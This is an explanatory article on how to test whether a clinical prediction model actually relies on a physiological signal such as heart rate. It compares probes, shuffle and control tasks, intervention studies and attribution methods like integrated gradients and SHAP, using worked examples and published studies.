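# Testing whether a clinical prediction model relies on a particular physiological signal

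## What it means to say that a clinical model uses a signal

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses information about a patient to estimate, usually as a probability, whether the patient has a condition or will develop it. *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)* divides these models into diagnostic ones, for outcomes already present, and prognostic ones, for outcomes still to come. The traditional form for short-term outcomes is logistic regression. Each input gets a weight, and the weighted inputs add up to the log-odds of the outcome, which is the logarithm of the probability that it occurs divided by the probability that it does not. A fixed formula then turns the log-odds into a probability. Many newer models are neural networks, which pass the inputs through successive layers of calculation. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons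 and colleagues, 2024) gives guidance on reporting both regression models and neural networks.

A clinical prediction model's inputs include physiological signals such as heart rate, oxygen saturation or the amount of insulin still active in the body. A model can contain information about one of these signals that has no effect on its output. Researchers have to test whether the information affects the output, and the available tests do not all measure the same thing.

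The form in which a signal reaches the model limits how a tester can change it. In a patient's record, heart rate and lactate (a product of metabolism that rises when tissues lack oxygen) each have their own cell, and a tester can replace the number there. *Vital Trace* (2026) describes tests that change a mean arterial pressure below 65 mmHg to 75, or an oxygen saturation below 92% to 95%, and check whether the predicted risk falls. In an electrocardiogram (ECG), heart rate is the spacing of beats along the whole trace, so there is no single number to replace. Syed (2026), in *Feedback-Robust AI for Patient Knowledge Graphs*, uses a model that recognises states such as low blood pressure in 30-second windows of ECG, pulse, arterial-pressure and respiration waveforms. Signals in images and sound recordings are harder still to change. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) note in *Algorithmic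 encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that neural networks can estimate systolic blood pressure from photographs of the retina, but such a photograph has no separate blood pressure value to edit. A language model may get the heart rate from a phrase in a case description, such as "pulse 120" or just "tachycardic". The same signal can also reach a model in several of these forms at once, and changing one leaves the others in place.

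### Four claims about one signal

Take heart rate and sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. Someone who remarks that a sepsis model "uses" heart rate may have any of four things in mind:

- Heart rate is associated with sepsis. Patients with sepsis have faster hearts, on average, than patients without it.
- Heart rate causes sepsis, or makes it worse. Slowing the heart would change what happens to the patient.
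- The model encodes heart rate. An analyst could recover the patient's heart rate from the model's internal state.
- The model relies on heart rate. Its output changes when someone sets heart rate to another value.

Reliance does not follow from any of the other three. Two bedside scores show this for association. *Accuracy and interobserver-agreement of respiratory rate measurements by healthcare professionals* (Latten, Spek and colleagues, 2019) gives the scoring rules for both. The SIRS criteria (Systemic Inflammatory Response Syndrome) add a point for a heart rate above 90 beats per minute. The qSOFA score (quick Sepsis-related Organ Failure Assessment) has three items: a respiratory rate of 22 or more, altered mentation, and a systolic blood pressure of 100 or less. A fast heart rate is associated with sepsis whichever score is used, but no heart rate can change the qSOFA total.

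Whether a fast heart rate harms patients with sepsis is a question about the body, and doctors have tested it by experiment. *Study into the reversal of septic shock with landiolol (beta blockade)* is the protocol of a randomised trial, STRESS-L, that planned to enrol 340 patients with septic shock and a heart rate of at least 95. Half of them would receive landiolol, a drug that slows the heart, to bring the rate down to between 80 and 94. *Efficacy and Safety of Landiolol in the Treatment of Tachycardia* pools three such trials. Heart rate at 96 hours was about 6 beats per minute lower with the drug, and deaths within 28 days did not differ significantly (relative risk 1.07, 95% confidence interval 0.72 to 1.58). *Mortality in septic patients treated with short-acting betablockers* also finds no reduction in short-term mortality, although earlier pooled analyses had found one. The trials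 leave the causal question partly open, because the confidence interval is wide enough to include a real benefit or a real harm, and because beta-blockers may do more than slow the heart. But neither scoring rule depends on the answer. SIRS would add its point for a fast heart rate even if a fast heart rate did no damage, and qSOFA has no item for infection, even though infection certainly causes sepsis.

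A model can also rely on a signal but misrepresent its causal effect on the outcome. In *Causality in digital medicine* (2021), the machine-learning researcher Jonathan Richens recounts how algorithms trained to predict death from pneumonia treated asthma as protective, because patients with asthma had received more aggressive treatment and so had died less often. The algorithms relied on asthma, and the association in the data was real, but asthma itself raises the risk. *Null importance* (2026) formally defines a feature as causally irrelevant if the distribution of the outcome stays the same whatever value an intervention gives the feature. A model's output may still depend on such a feature.

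The claim that a model encodes a signal is the one most easily mistaken for the claim that it relies on the signal, because both are about the model. In a typical neural network, the output is a weighted sum of the numbers in the layer before it. Suppose that layer has two numbers, a and b, the disease output is a + b, and a − b happens to equal the patient's heart rate. The heart rate can be computed exactly from a and b, but changing a − b while keeping a + b fixed has no effect on the output. Glocker and colleagues argue that, in chest X-ray models, the presence of information in the network's internal representation is not sufficient evidence that the final layer uses it.

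Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, tried to measure the gap between encoding and use on 230,697 chest X-rays. They used the AUROC, which scores how well a classifier ranks patients, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the networks' internal state with an AUROC of 0.942. The researchers then subtracted the part of the internal state that sex predicts linearly and retrained the classifiers that detect findings such as fluid in the lungs. The AUROC of those classifiers fell by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to decode, at 0.774, but removing it lowered the AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 characteristics they examined. How strongly a network encodes a characteristic is evidently a poor guide to how much its predictions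 need it. Because the researchers retrained the classifiers, these figures describe what a new classifier can do without the information, not how an existing classifier's output would have changed. Kim and colleagues describe the measure as associational.

### Equal accuracy, different reliance

A model can predict well without relying on the right signals. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) explain why in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*. Many different models can fit the same data almost equally well, and one analyst's model may rely on entirely different inputs from another's. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses give different accounts of the same encounter.

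*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) describes an extreme case in which two yes-or-no inputs always agree and a model returns the first. A second model could return the other input instead. The two models would give the same output for every possible patient, so no test set could distinguish them by accuracy. But flipping the first input while leaving the second unchanged would change only the first model's output.

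Real signals never agree this perfectly, but the difficulty remains. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models of comparable performance that reach the same decision from different input features. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) concludes that, in medical diagnosis, the highest accuracy is not a sufficient reason to choose a model. People usually take insulin with meals, as *The importance of interpreting machine learning models for blood glucose prediction* notes, and two equally accurate glucose forecasting models can respond to insulin in opposite directions. A model may even be highly accurate because it relies on the wrong signal. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, describe a pneumonia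 detector that had learned to recognise X-rays from a device in the emergency room, where pneumonia was more common. This helped on the data at hand but would be useless in a hospital without that device.

### Setting a signal and observing it

Reliance is a difference between two outputs for the same patient:

f(x with S set to s′) − f(x)

Here x stands for all the patient's inputs, f(x) for the model's output, S for the physiological signal being tested, and s′ for the value the tester gives it. Consider a patient with a heart rate of 110, a respiratory rate of 24, and a normal temperature, white-cell count, blood pressure and mental state. The patient's SIRS total is 2, which counts as positive. If the tester changes only the heart rate, to 80, the total drops to 1, which is negative, so SIRS's reliance on heart rate is −1 point. The qSOFA total is 1 before and after the change, so qSOFA's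 reliance on heart rate is zero.

The result depends on the choice of s′. If the tester had replaced the heart rate of 110 with 100 instead of 80, SIRS would have stayed at 2, because 110 and 100 are both above the threshold. A single difference of zero therefore does not show that a model does not use a signal. The difference must be zero for every patient and every value of interest. The result also depends on which inputs the tester holds fixed. This example measures direct reliance, because the respiratory rate stayed at 24. To measure total reliance, the tester lets the inputs that depend on heart rate change with it.

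Fisher and colleagues use "model reliance" for a related but different quantity, which is the model's average error after scrambling an input across patients, divided by its ordinary error. A value of 2 means that scrambling doubles the error, and a value of 1 means that the error doesn't change. This ratio measures how much the model's accuracy depends on the input across a whole population, and calculating it requires the true outcomes. Calculating the difference defined above requires only the model and one patient's inputs.

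In the definition, to "set" a patient's heart rate means to overwrite that input and run the model again. An analyst could instead sort patients by heart rate and compare the outputs for the fast and slow groups, but patients with fast hearts also tend to breathe faster and run higher temperatures, so this comparison mixes the contributions of all these inputs. In causal inference, notation introduced by the computer scientist Judea Pearl distinguishes observing a value from setting it. E(Y | X = x) is the average of Y among cases where X happens to equal x, and E(Y | do(X = x)) is the average of Y when someone makes X equal to x.

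The statistical association between two signals can have the opposite sign from the physical effect of one on the other. During surgery, turning up the ventilator lowers the carbon dioxide in exhaled breath, because faster ventilation removes carbon dioxide from the body. But anaesthetists turn up the ventilator when carbon dioxide is high. In records of 3,442 surgical cases, Syed found that standard methods which look for one series tracking or preceding another gave the relation the wrong sign, because they reflected the anaesthetists' response to high carbon dioxide. Syed recovered the physical effect, a fall of 0.69 mmHg after a minute, by comparing moments when the ventilator rate went up with matched moments when it did not.

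A researcher can run a model repeatedly with different heart rates and compare its outputs. The same comparison is impossible in a patient, because no one can observe both what happened and what would have happened to the same person under another heart rate. Janzing and colleagues justify this kind of test by distinguishing a patient's true features from the values entered into the algorithm. A tester doesn't need to know how heart rate and breathing affect each other in the body, because the only causal fact the test requires is that the inputs cause the output.

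Ordinary measurement error can also make the input differ from the feature. Latten and colleagues showed 448 healthcare professionals a video of a volunteer breathing 19 times a minute, and 68 of them recorded a rate above 20, enough to add a SIRS point even though the volunteer's breathing had not changed. A test of reliance deliberately changes the input without changing the feature, so its result likewise describes the score rather than the volunteer.

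### Who asks, and what they do with the answer

Glocker and colleagues include clinicians, patients, developers, regulators and policy makers among those who need to know what information a model uses. Their reasons differ. A developer who finds that the output depends on respiratory rate, for example, has reason to insist on careful counting. In Latten and colleagues' survey, counting errors changed 37.1% of scores on the Modified Early Warning Score, another bedside rule. If the output does not depend on respiratory rate, the developer can drop the input and save nurses some work.

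Auditors check whether a model relies on things that are irrelevant to the diagnosis. In *Causality in digital medicine*, the computational biologist Caroline Uhler describes skin-cancer networks that used bandages as evidence that a lesion was malignant. An auditor who finds this kind of reliance can keep the model out of clinical use. A regulator can compare the manufacturer's account of how the product works with test results, and restrict the product's use where they differ.

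Clinicians tend to face this question at the bedside. If a patient is taking a drug that slows the heart, a score that relies on heart rate may be lower than the illness warrants, and the clinician should allow for that. Patients also have reasons to ask when they use patient-facing decision support, which is software that gives them predictions or advice directly. Someone with diabetes who forgot to log an insulin dose would want to know whether logging it would have changed the app's advice.

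### A two-input model with a known answer

With a large network nobody knows the right answer in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a method for detecting reliance has worked. A model small enough to solve by hand avoids this. Let H be heart rate and R respiratory rate, both in standardised units, so that 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The correlation between them is 0.8. The model's predicted log-odds of disease are

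f(H, R) = 2H

and the patient has H = 1 and R = 1. The log-odds are therefore 2, which corresponds to a probability of 88%.

R does not appear in the formula, so changing it to 0, −1 or any other value while H stays at 1 leaves the log-odds at 2. Reliance on R is zero for this patient and all others. Changing H to 0 lowers the log-odds from 2 to 0, so reliance on H is −2 for that change, and the probability drops from 88% to 50%. A reliance figure needs a stated scale because the same change in log-odds can produce different changes in probability. For a patient with H = 3, changing H to 2 also lowers the log-odds by 2, but the probability drops only from 99.8% to 98.2%.

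R looks very different in observational data. If H and R follow a joint normal distribution, patients with R = 1 have an average H of 0.8 and average log-odds of 1.6, while patients with R = −1 have average log-odds of −1.6. Across the population, the model's output and respiratory rate have a correlation of 0.8. An analyst who saw only the records and the predictions could easily conclude that respiratory rate was one of the model's main inputs.

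The correlation of 0.8 is illustrative, and it is high. *Respiratory rate and its associations with disease and lifestyle factors*, a study of the general population, reports a rank correlation of 0.368 between the two rates. In a real ward, R would carry information about the patient's prospects. *Temporal patterns of respiratory rate exposure and mortality in critically ill patients* cites a finding that a rate above 27 in the preceding 72 hours predicted cardiopulmonary arrest with a sensitivity of 0.54 and a specificity of 0.83. An analyst would therefore have good medical reasons to expect a model to rely on R. The model in this example does not, so if a method shows an effect of R on its output, the method has detected the correlation between the two rates.

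## What probes show about a model

A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to predict a signal from another model's internal state. Fitting one takes little compute and leaves the model under test unchanged, so it is often the first test researchers run. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers wanted to know whether neural networks that process language contain information such as grammatical categories or sentence length. The main criticism of probing also comes from language research, so some of the experiments below involve words rather than patients.

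### Fitting and scoring a probe

Suppose the question is whether a sepsis network encodes heart rate. The tester first freezes the network, so that none of the later steps can alter its weights. The tester then runs patients' records through it and saves, for each patient, the numbers that one layer produces. This list of numbers, h, often has hundreds of entries. Each h is paired with the patient's measured heart rate, s. For a continuous signal like this one, the usual probe is a ridge regression, which chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

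Σ (sᵢ − w·hᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The first term is the squared prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, which keeps the probe from fitting noise. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty. For a yes-or-no signal, such as whether oxygen saturation is below 92%, the tester would use logistic regression instead.

Finally, the tester scores the probe on patients whose data were not used to fit it. The score for a ridge probe is usually R², the share of the signal's variance that the probe's predictions explain. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that predicts the average for everyone scores 0.

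The recordings used to fit a probe and those used to test it must come from different patients. Two recordings from one person resemble each other, so a probe fitted on the first may get the second right by using features specific to that person. Treating such recordings as independent also understates the margin of error. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) scored probes on 15,312 segments of brain recording from only four people. Treating the segments as independent would have made the confidence intervals 14 to 31 times too narrow, and 27 of 28 pairs of models would have appeared distinguishable when the data could distinguish only 9.

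A probe can score well on a signal that the model doesn't use. In the two-input model from the previous section, f(H, R) = 2H, the internal state is a single number, 2H. Heart rate and respiratory rate have a correlation of 0.8, so the best linear probe for respiratory rate predicts 0.8H, and its R² is 0.8² = 0.64. Most researchers would call that a clear success, even though respiratory rate has no effect on the output. For the patient with H = 1 and R = 1, the probe estimates R as 0.8. If the tester overwrites R with −1, the estimate is still 0.8, because the internal state depends only on heart rate, which the probe uses as a proxy for respiratory rate.

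### What the controls rule out

The simplest control is to shuffle the heart rates among the patients and fit the probe again. The shuffled values have no relation to the model's internal states, so the held-out score should drop to the level of guessing. If it doesn't, information is leaking from the fitting data into the test data, or the tester has misjudged what guessing would score. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports ten such shuffles per probe. On a bracket-matching task, the control probes scored between 0.2415 and 0.2432, against a guessing baseline of 0.2423, while the real probes reached 1.000. The shuffle moved each sequence's labels as a block. The clinical equivalent would be giving each patient another patient's entire heart-rate series, so that the shuffled values still rise and fall as heart rates do.

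The probe for respiratory rate in the two-input model would pass this control, scoring 0.64 against roughly zero. To detect a proxy, the tester needs to shuffle labels only among cases with the same proxy value. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used this method on language models. Its probes predicted whether transplanting an internal state into another run would succeed. States from early positions succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well by recognising position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. The real probes still beat these controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 in one model and 0.263 in the other. In the two-input model, the tester would shuffle respiratory rate only among patients with the same heart rate. The shuffled values would have the same relation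 to H as the real ones, so the control probe would also score 0.64. This would indicate that the internal state contains nothing about respiratory rate beyond what can be predicted from heart rate. The method only works for proxies that someone has thought of and measured.

A probe may also score well because it has learned the task itself, rather than because the model encodes the signal. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this by giving each distinct word a random part-of-speech tag and keeping that tag wherever the word appears. Because the tags are random, a probe can learn this control task only by memorising the tag for each word. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe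 with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real tags, but the larger one could memorise many more of the random ones. A hospital version might assign a random heart rate to each monitor or diagnosis code and test whether the probe can learn that too.

Testers can also limit the probe's capacity. If an internal state preserves the whole input, a flexible enough probe can learn any task from it. For example, if a network merely passed an ECG along, such a probe could learn to find and count the heartbeats, but this would not show that the network does so. Shrinking the hidden layer of Hewitt and Liang's probe from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered its accuracy by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular remedy that randomly switches off parts of the probe during training,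 did not reliably help. However, a probe restricted to linear functions can miss a signal that the network encodes nonlinearly, so it is sensible to fit both linear and nonlinear probes and compare the results.

Voita and Titov proposed a different solution in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They measure code length, the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the internal states. This penalises a probe that needs a lot of effort to reach its accuracy. Truong (2026), in *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, cites a case from Voita and Titov's work where accuracy was 97.5% on the real task and 91.9% on the control task, but the code lengths were 85 and 470 kilobits.

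Control tasks have also been criticized. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. This gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of any probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had ranked the same probe best. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that internal states cannot themselves contain the information needed for a random task.

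None of these controls makes probe scores comparable across signals. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) recovered the speaker's identity from a speech model with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, but they drew no conclusion from this about which the model relies on more. Likewise, if heart rate is easier to decode than lactate from a clinical model, that doesn't show that the model relies more on heart rate.

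### From "decodable" to "used"

People who treat a successful probe as evidence of reliance seldom spell out the argument. It would have to run roughly like this:

1. A probe predicts the signal from the internal states of held-out patients, and clearly beats its controls.
2. The internal state therefore contains information about the signal.
3. Training would not have left that information there unless it helped to predict the disease.
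4. The model computes its output from the internal state, so whatever the state contains goes into the output.
5. The output therefore relies on the signal.

The first inference, from a good score to information in the internal state, is sound as long as "about the signal" covers proxies.

A probe can find information in a model that did not help with the task the model was trained on. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe could still tell past from present in one of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was 82.4% after training on the same number of ordinary sentence pairs. Much of the information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which had been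 trained on other text. In a related comparison, replacing those vectors with random ones lowered the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%. If a clinical model is built on a large pretrained network, a signal that a probe finds in it may likewise be left over from the pretraining.

A model's internal state can also contain information that does not affect its output. In the previous section's example with a and b, heart rate could vary without changing the output. In *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020), a linear probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer, but erasing this information did not harm the language model's word predictions. Across six grammatical properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how much erasing the property affected predictions. Six is a small sample for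 a correlation, so the phrase example is stronger evidence.

When Belinkov reviewed the field in *Probing Classifiers* (2021), it was already common to criticise probing studies for showing correlation rather than causation, and for using poor baselines and badly chosen probes. According to Truong's summary, the review suggests using interventions to test any claim that a model uses the information a probe finds.

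Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, state the point formally. Let φ be the internal state, M the signal and f the classifier's output. The classifier uses M if there are two values m₁ and m₂ for which

P(f | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f | do(M = m₂))

They prove by example that a probe can decode M from φ even when these two distributions are equal for every choice of m₁ and m₂. Let φ = (M, Z), where Z is independent of M, and let the classifier return the sign of Z. A probe that returns the first entry of φ recovers M exactly. But the classifier's output depends only on Z, and no intervention on M changes Z, so the two distributions are equal.

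Su and Zhang work on drone video, but the proof holds for any kind of data, provided that setting M does not change Z. In the two-input model, direct reliance on respiratory rate is zero, but total reliance can be nonzero if respiratory rate affects heart rate.

### A planted shortcut in EEG recordings

A proof that something is possible doesn't show that it happens in networks trained on physiological data. Mussabayeva and colleagues provide the best evidence that it does. They used electroencephalograms (EEGs), which record voltages on the scalp relative to a reference, such as the average of all the electrodes, an electrode at the top of the head, or the two ears linked together. The choice of reference changes the traces but not the brain activity behind them. The researchers prepared every recording with all three references and passed the results through a frozen network. A probe identified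 the reference with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

They then fitted two linear classifiers on the same internal states to tell normal recordings from abnormal ones. The first classifier's training data paired one of the references with abnormal recordings, so the classifier could use that reference as a shortcut to the diagnosis. In the second classifier's training data, the reference was unrelated to the diagnosis. They froze both classifiers and scored them on the same 185 held-out recordings, reweighting the recordings so that the association between reference and diagnosis matched the first classifier's training data, disappeared, or reversed.

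| Association in the test data | Classifier trained with the shortcut (AUROC) | Classifier trained without it (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.828 | 0.768 |
| None | 0.722 | 0.768 |
| Reversed | 0.599 | 0.768 |

Both classifiers take their input from the same internal states, so the probe score is the same for both. No probe of those states could have distinguished the classifiers, however well controlled it was.

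For one normal recording, the classifier trained with the shortcut gave a 75.9% probability of abnormality under the average reference, and 14.0% and 18.5% under the other two. The other classifier's probabilities stayed between 31.6% and 35.6%. These comparisons are interventions, because the reference changes while the brain activity stays fixed. Over the full set of recordings, changing the reference flipped the decision of the classifier trained with the shortcut in 44.5% of cases, and that of the other classifier in 13.8%. The second classifier's decisions therefore still depend partly on the reference, although its AUROC is steady because its errors don't follow the association.

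The test is informative because the researchers planted the shortcut and so knew the right answer in advance, as with the two-input model. Only one classifier had a reason to rely on the reference, so they could check that the test detected reliance in that classifier and not in the other. A planted shortcut can't show how often real models rely on shortcuts, and the recording reference is a property of the equipment, not a physiological signal. The AUROC figures come from one trained network, but the result held in all ten that the researchers audited.

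They also applied the test to a real association between recording device and diagnosis, in 8,888 ECGs from two devices at one site. Normal ECGs made up 82% of the recordings from one device and 29% from the other. Among patients with the same diagnosis label, a probe could identify the device from the networks ECGFounder and CLEF-Small with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.90. Reversing the association lowered the ECGFounder classifier's AUROC by 0.023 more than its control's, and the CLEF-Small classifier's by 0.060 more. ECGFounder therefore relied less on the device, even though the device was easier to decode from it. Two networks are too few to establish a trend, but this result shows that ranking models by probe score can get the order of reliance wrong. The evidence is weaker than in the EEG experiment because nobody can re-record an old ECG on another device. The device is also associated with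 the recording year and the mix of patients, and a classifier given only age, sex and recording year was about as vulnerable to the reversal (0.061) as the CLEF-Small classifier.

### Race in chest X-rays

An earlier study found that networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays also contain information about the patient's race, and concluded that such models probably use it in their decisions. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the chest X-ray paper discussed above, repeated the probe on four networks. The probe recovered race with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.80, depending on the group, from a network trained to detect disease in all patients, and 0.77 to 0.79 from one trained only on White patients. It also reached 0.77 to 0.79 on a network trained on everyday photographs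 and no X-rays, and 0.67 to 0.75 on a network with random weights.

These comparisons are evidence against the idea that the network encodes race because it was trained to detect disease. The X-rays contain information about race, and many kinds of processing preserve enough of it for a probe to detect. The disease model could still use that information, so the researchers plotted its internal features and outputs by group. They saw no obvious pattern for race, but statistical tests found some association between being Black and the output for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). The model was also worse at detecting effusion in Black patients, even on test sets balanced for age and disease prevalence.

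Glocker and colleagues found no strong evidence that the models use race information, but warn that their plots could miss weak correlations. Their methods were all observational. They did not change the race-related content of an image and measure the effect on the output, so whether these models rely on race remains open.

### Clinical covariates in prostate MRI

*Causal-Adversarial Probing of Clinical Covariates for Prostate MRI Grading* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds the probe into the training of networks that predict from an MRI scan whether a prostate cancer is of grade group 2 or higher. During training, a second output predicts a clinical variable, such as the patient's age, from the network's internal state. Training adjusts that output to predict age well, and adjusts the rest of the network to make age harder to predict while still grading the cancer. The researchers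 trained a separate network for each of 12 variables and compared each network with a baseline trained normally. The baseline's AUROC was 67.63% on the hospital's own patients and 64.60% on 576 patients from another study.

| Variable suppressed | Change in AUROC, same hospital (points) | Change in AUROC, other study (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate volume | −7.61 | −3.15 |
| PSA (a protein in the blood) | −1.91 | −1.54 |
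| Age | +1.23 | +0.78 |
| Body-mass index | +0.84 | −0.50 |
| Alcohol use | +1.42 | +0.47 |

Wang and colleagues take the losses as a sign that prostate volume and PSA carry useful information about the disease, and the gains as a sign that age, body-mass index and alcohol use had interfered with prediction. They call this a sensitivity analysis, not proof of causation.

Conclusions about what the baseline model relies on call for more caution, for two reasons. First, the drop comes from retraining, as in Kim and colleagues' chest X-ray study, so it doesn't show how the original network's output would change if someone altered the prostate volume. Second, PSA isn't an input, so the network could only have encoded features visible in the scan that correlate with PSA.

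The other reason is that suppression raised the AUROC at the same hospital for ten of the 12 variables. The ten included two versions of the radiologist's own suspicion score, which should be informative about cancer. The extra training objective may help a little regardless of the variable. A sham edit, which applies the same procedure to a meaningless label, would show how much of the gain for age or alcohol use comes from the procedure. The loss for prostate volume is much harder to explain this way, and it recurred in the other study and with a different type of network.

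### What a probe is good for

Sometimes we only need to know whether information can be decoded from a model. Shen and colleagues give the example of privacy, where it matters whether a model stores a speaker's identity, regardless of what the model does with it.

Probes can identify signals that a model might rely on. A tester with 30 signals to check can probe for all of them in an afternoon, then run the more laborious interventions on those the probes detect, starting with the signals whose use would be most troubling.

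A tester can also use probes to decide where to intervene. Fitting one probe per layer shows where the signal is easiest to recover, and the weights w of a linear probe give a direction along which to edit the internal state. In the ECG study, Mussabayeva and colleagues used a probe to find a direction for the recording device, then removed that direction. For ECGFounder this eliminated 91% of the excess loss and barely reduced accuracy. For CLEF-Small it eliminated 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, because the direction also carried information about the diagnosis. Choosing the layer takes some care, because the layer with the highest probe accuracy may not have the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang found slightly higher accuracy in the first layer of a language model than in the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4).

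Su and Zhang list three possible explanations for a failed probe: the internal state lacks the signal, the probe is too weak to extract it, or the sample is too small. In their audit, the smallest correlation the test could reliably detect was 0.599, and the observed correlation was 0.080, so the result is very weak evidence about the network. With enough patients, a failed linear probe rules out a linear trace of the signal above a certain size in the layer tested.

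A model can still rely on a signal that a probe fails to detect. Elazar and colleagues write that if a probe does no better than chance, the model cannot be using the information, and Glocker and colleagues likewise call a positive probe a necessary condition for use. This is reasonable for a characteristic that pushes the output in one direction, but many physiological signals are dangerous at both extremes. Suppose M is a patient's heart rate in standardised units, normally distributed around 0, and the internal state and the output are both M². Heart rates equally far above and below the average give the same internal state, so no probe can predict M better than guessing the average, and R² is zero. But changing M from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 4.

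## What attribution scores show about a model

An attribution score is the share of a model's output that a method credits to one input. If a sepsis model gives a patient a log-odds of 2, an attribution method might divide that into 1.4 for heart rate, 0.5 for lactate and 0.1 for everything else. A probe examines only the model's internal state, but attribution methods work from the output, so they can in principle distinguish an input that the model uses from one that it merely encodes. Medical researchers use attribution methods often. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2026), a review of about 409 brain-imaging studies, observes that medical imaging relies mostly on post hoc methods, which explain the individual predictions of a finished model.

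### Gradients

The simplest score is the gradient, ∂f/∂xⱼ, which is the rate at which the output changes when input j changes slightly and the other inputs stay fixed. Standard software computes the gradients for all of a network's inputs in one backward pass. For an image or a waveform, researchers usually plot the size of each gradient as a heatmap, called a saliency map. In the two-input model f(H, R) = 2H, the gradient is 2 for heart rate and 0 for respiratory rate for every patient, which correctly shows that the model uses only heart rate.

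A gradient measures only how a model responds to very small changes in an input. For a patient with a heart rate of 110, the gradient of the SIRS score with respect to heart rate is zero, because a rate of 111 would give the same score, although a rate of 80 would remove a point. Smooth models have a milder version of this problem. In the two-input model, a patient with H = 3 has a 99.8% probability of disease, which can hardly rise further, so the gradient is only 0.005, compared with 0.21 for a patient with H = 1. Yet setting H to 0 would lower the first patient's probability to 50%.

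### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with this flattening by comparing the patient with a baseline, b, which is a reference input chosen by the analyst. The method moves from the baseline to the patient in a straight line, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the distance travelled in each input:

IGⱼ = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (b + α(x − b)) dα

For the patient with H = 3 and a baseline of H = 0, the average slope of the probability is 0.166. Multiplying this by 3 gives 0.498, the whole difference between 99.8% and 50%. For reasonably smooth models, the scores of all the inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for the patient and its output for the baseline, a property called completeness.

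The choice of baseline determines what the score means. For a patient with H = 1, the log-odds score for heart rate is 2 if the baseline is the average patient, 4 if it is a patient with H = −1, and 0 if it is another patient with H = 1. A score of zero may mean only that the patient and the baseline have the same heart rate. Analysts often use zeros as the baseline, which is sensible for standardised inputs, where zero is the average. On raw inputs, a baseline of zeros compares the patient with someone whose heart rate is zero.

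### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. The players join the team one at a time, and each gets the average of what they add over all the possible orders of joining. SHAP applies this to a model's inputs. Let v(S) be the model's average output when only the inputs in the set S have the patient's values and the rest are filled in from a reference distribution, usually the training data. With two inputs there are two orders of joining, so the scores are

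φ_H = ½[v(H) − v(∅)] + ½[v(H, R) − v(R)]

φ_R = ½[v(R) − v(∅)] + ½[v(H, R) − v(H)]

For the patient with H = 1 and R = 1, v(H, R) = 2 when both inputs are known. When neither is known, v(∅) is the average output, which is 0 because the average H is 0. When only heart rate is known, v(H) is also 2, because the output doesn't depend on the value filled in for respiratory rate. To calculate v(R), the analyst has to fill in a heart rate.

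One option is to draw heart rates from their marginal distribution, which means from all patients, regardless of how fast they breathe. Their average is 0, so v(R) = 0, and

φ_H = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 0) = 2.0

φ_R = ½(0 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0

The alternative is to draw heart rates conditionally, only from patients with R = 1. With a correlation of 0.8, these patients have an average H of 0.8, so v(R) = 1.6, and

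φ_H = ½(2 − 0) + ½(2 − 1.6) = 1.2

φ_R = ½(1.6 − 0) + ½(2 − 2) = 0.8

The scores add up to 2 in both versions, but the conditional version assigns 40% of the total to an input that the model doesn't use. In this example, that share is half the correlation, so even a correlation of 0.37, about what the general-population study found, would give respiratory rate 18%. A patient with H = 0 and R = 1 has log-odds of 0, exactly the average, yet conditional filling gives respiratory rate +0.8 and heart rate −0.8.

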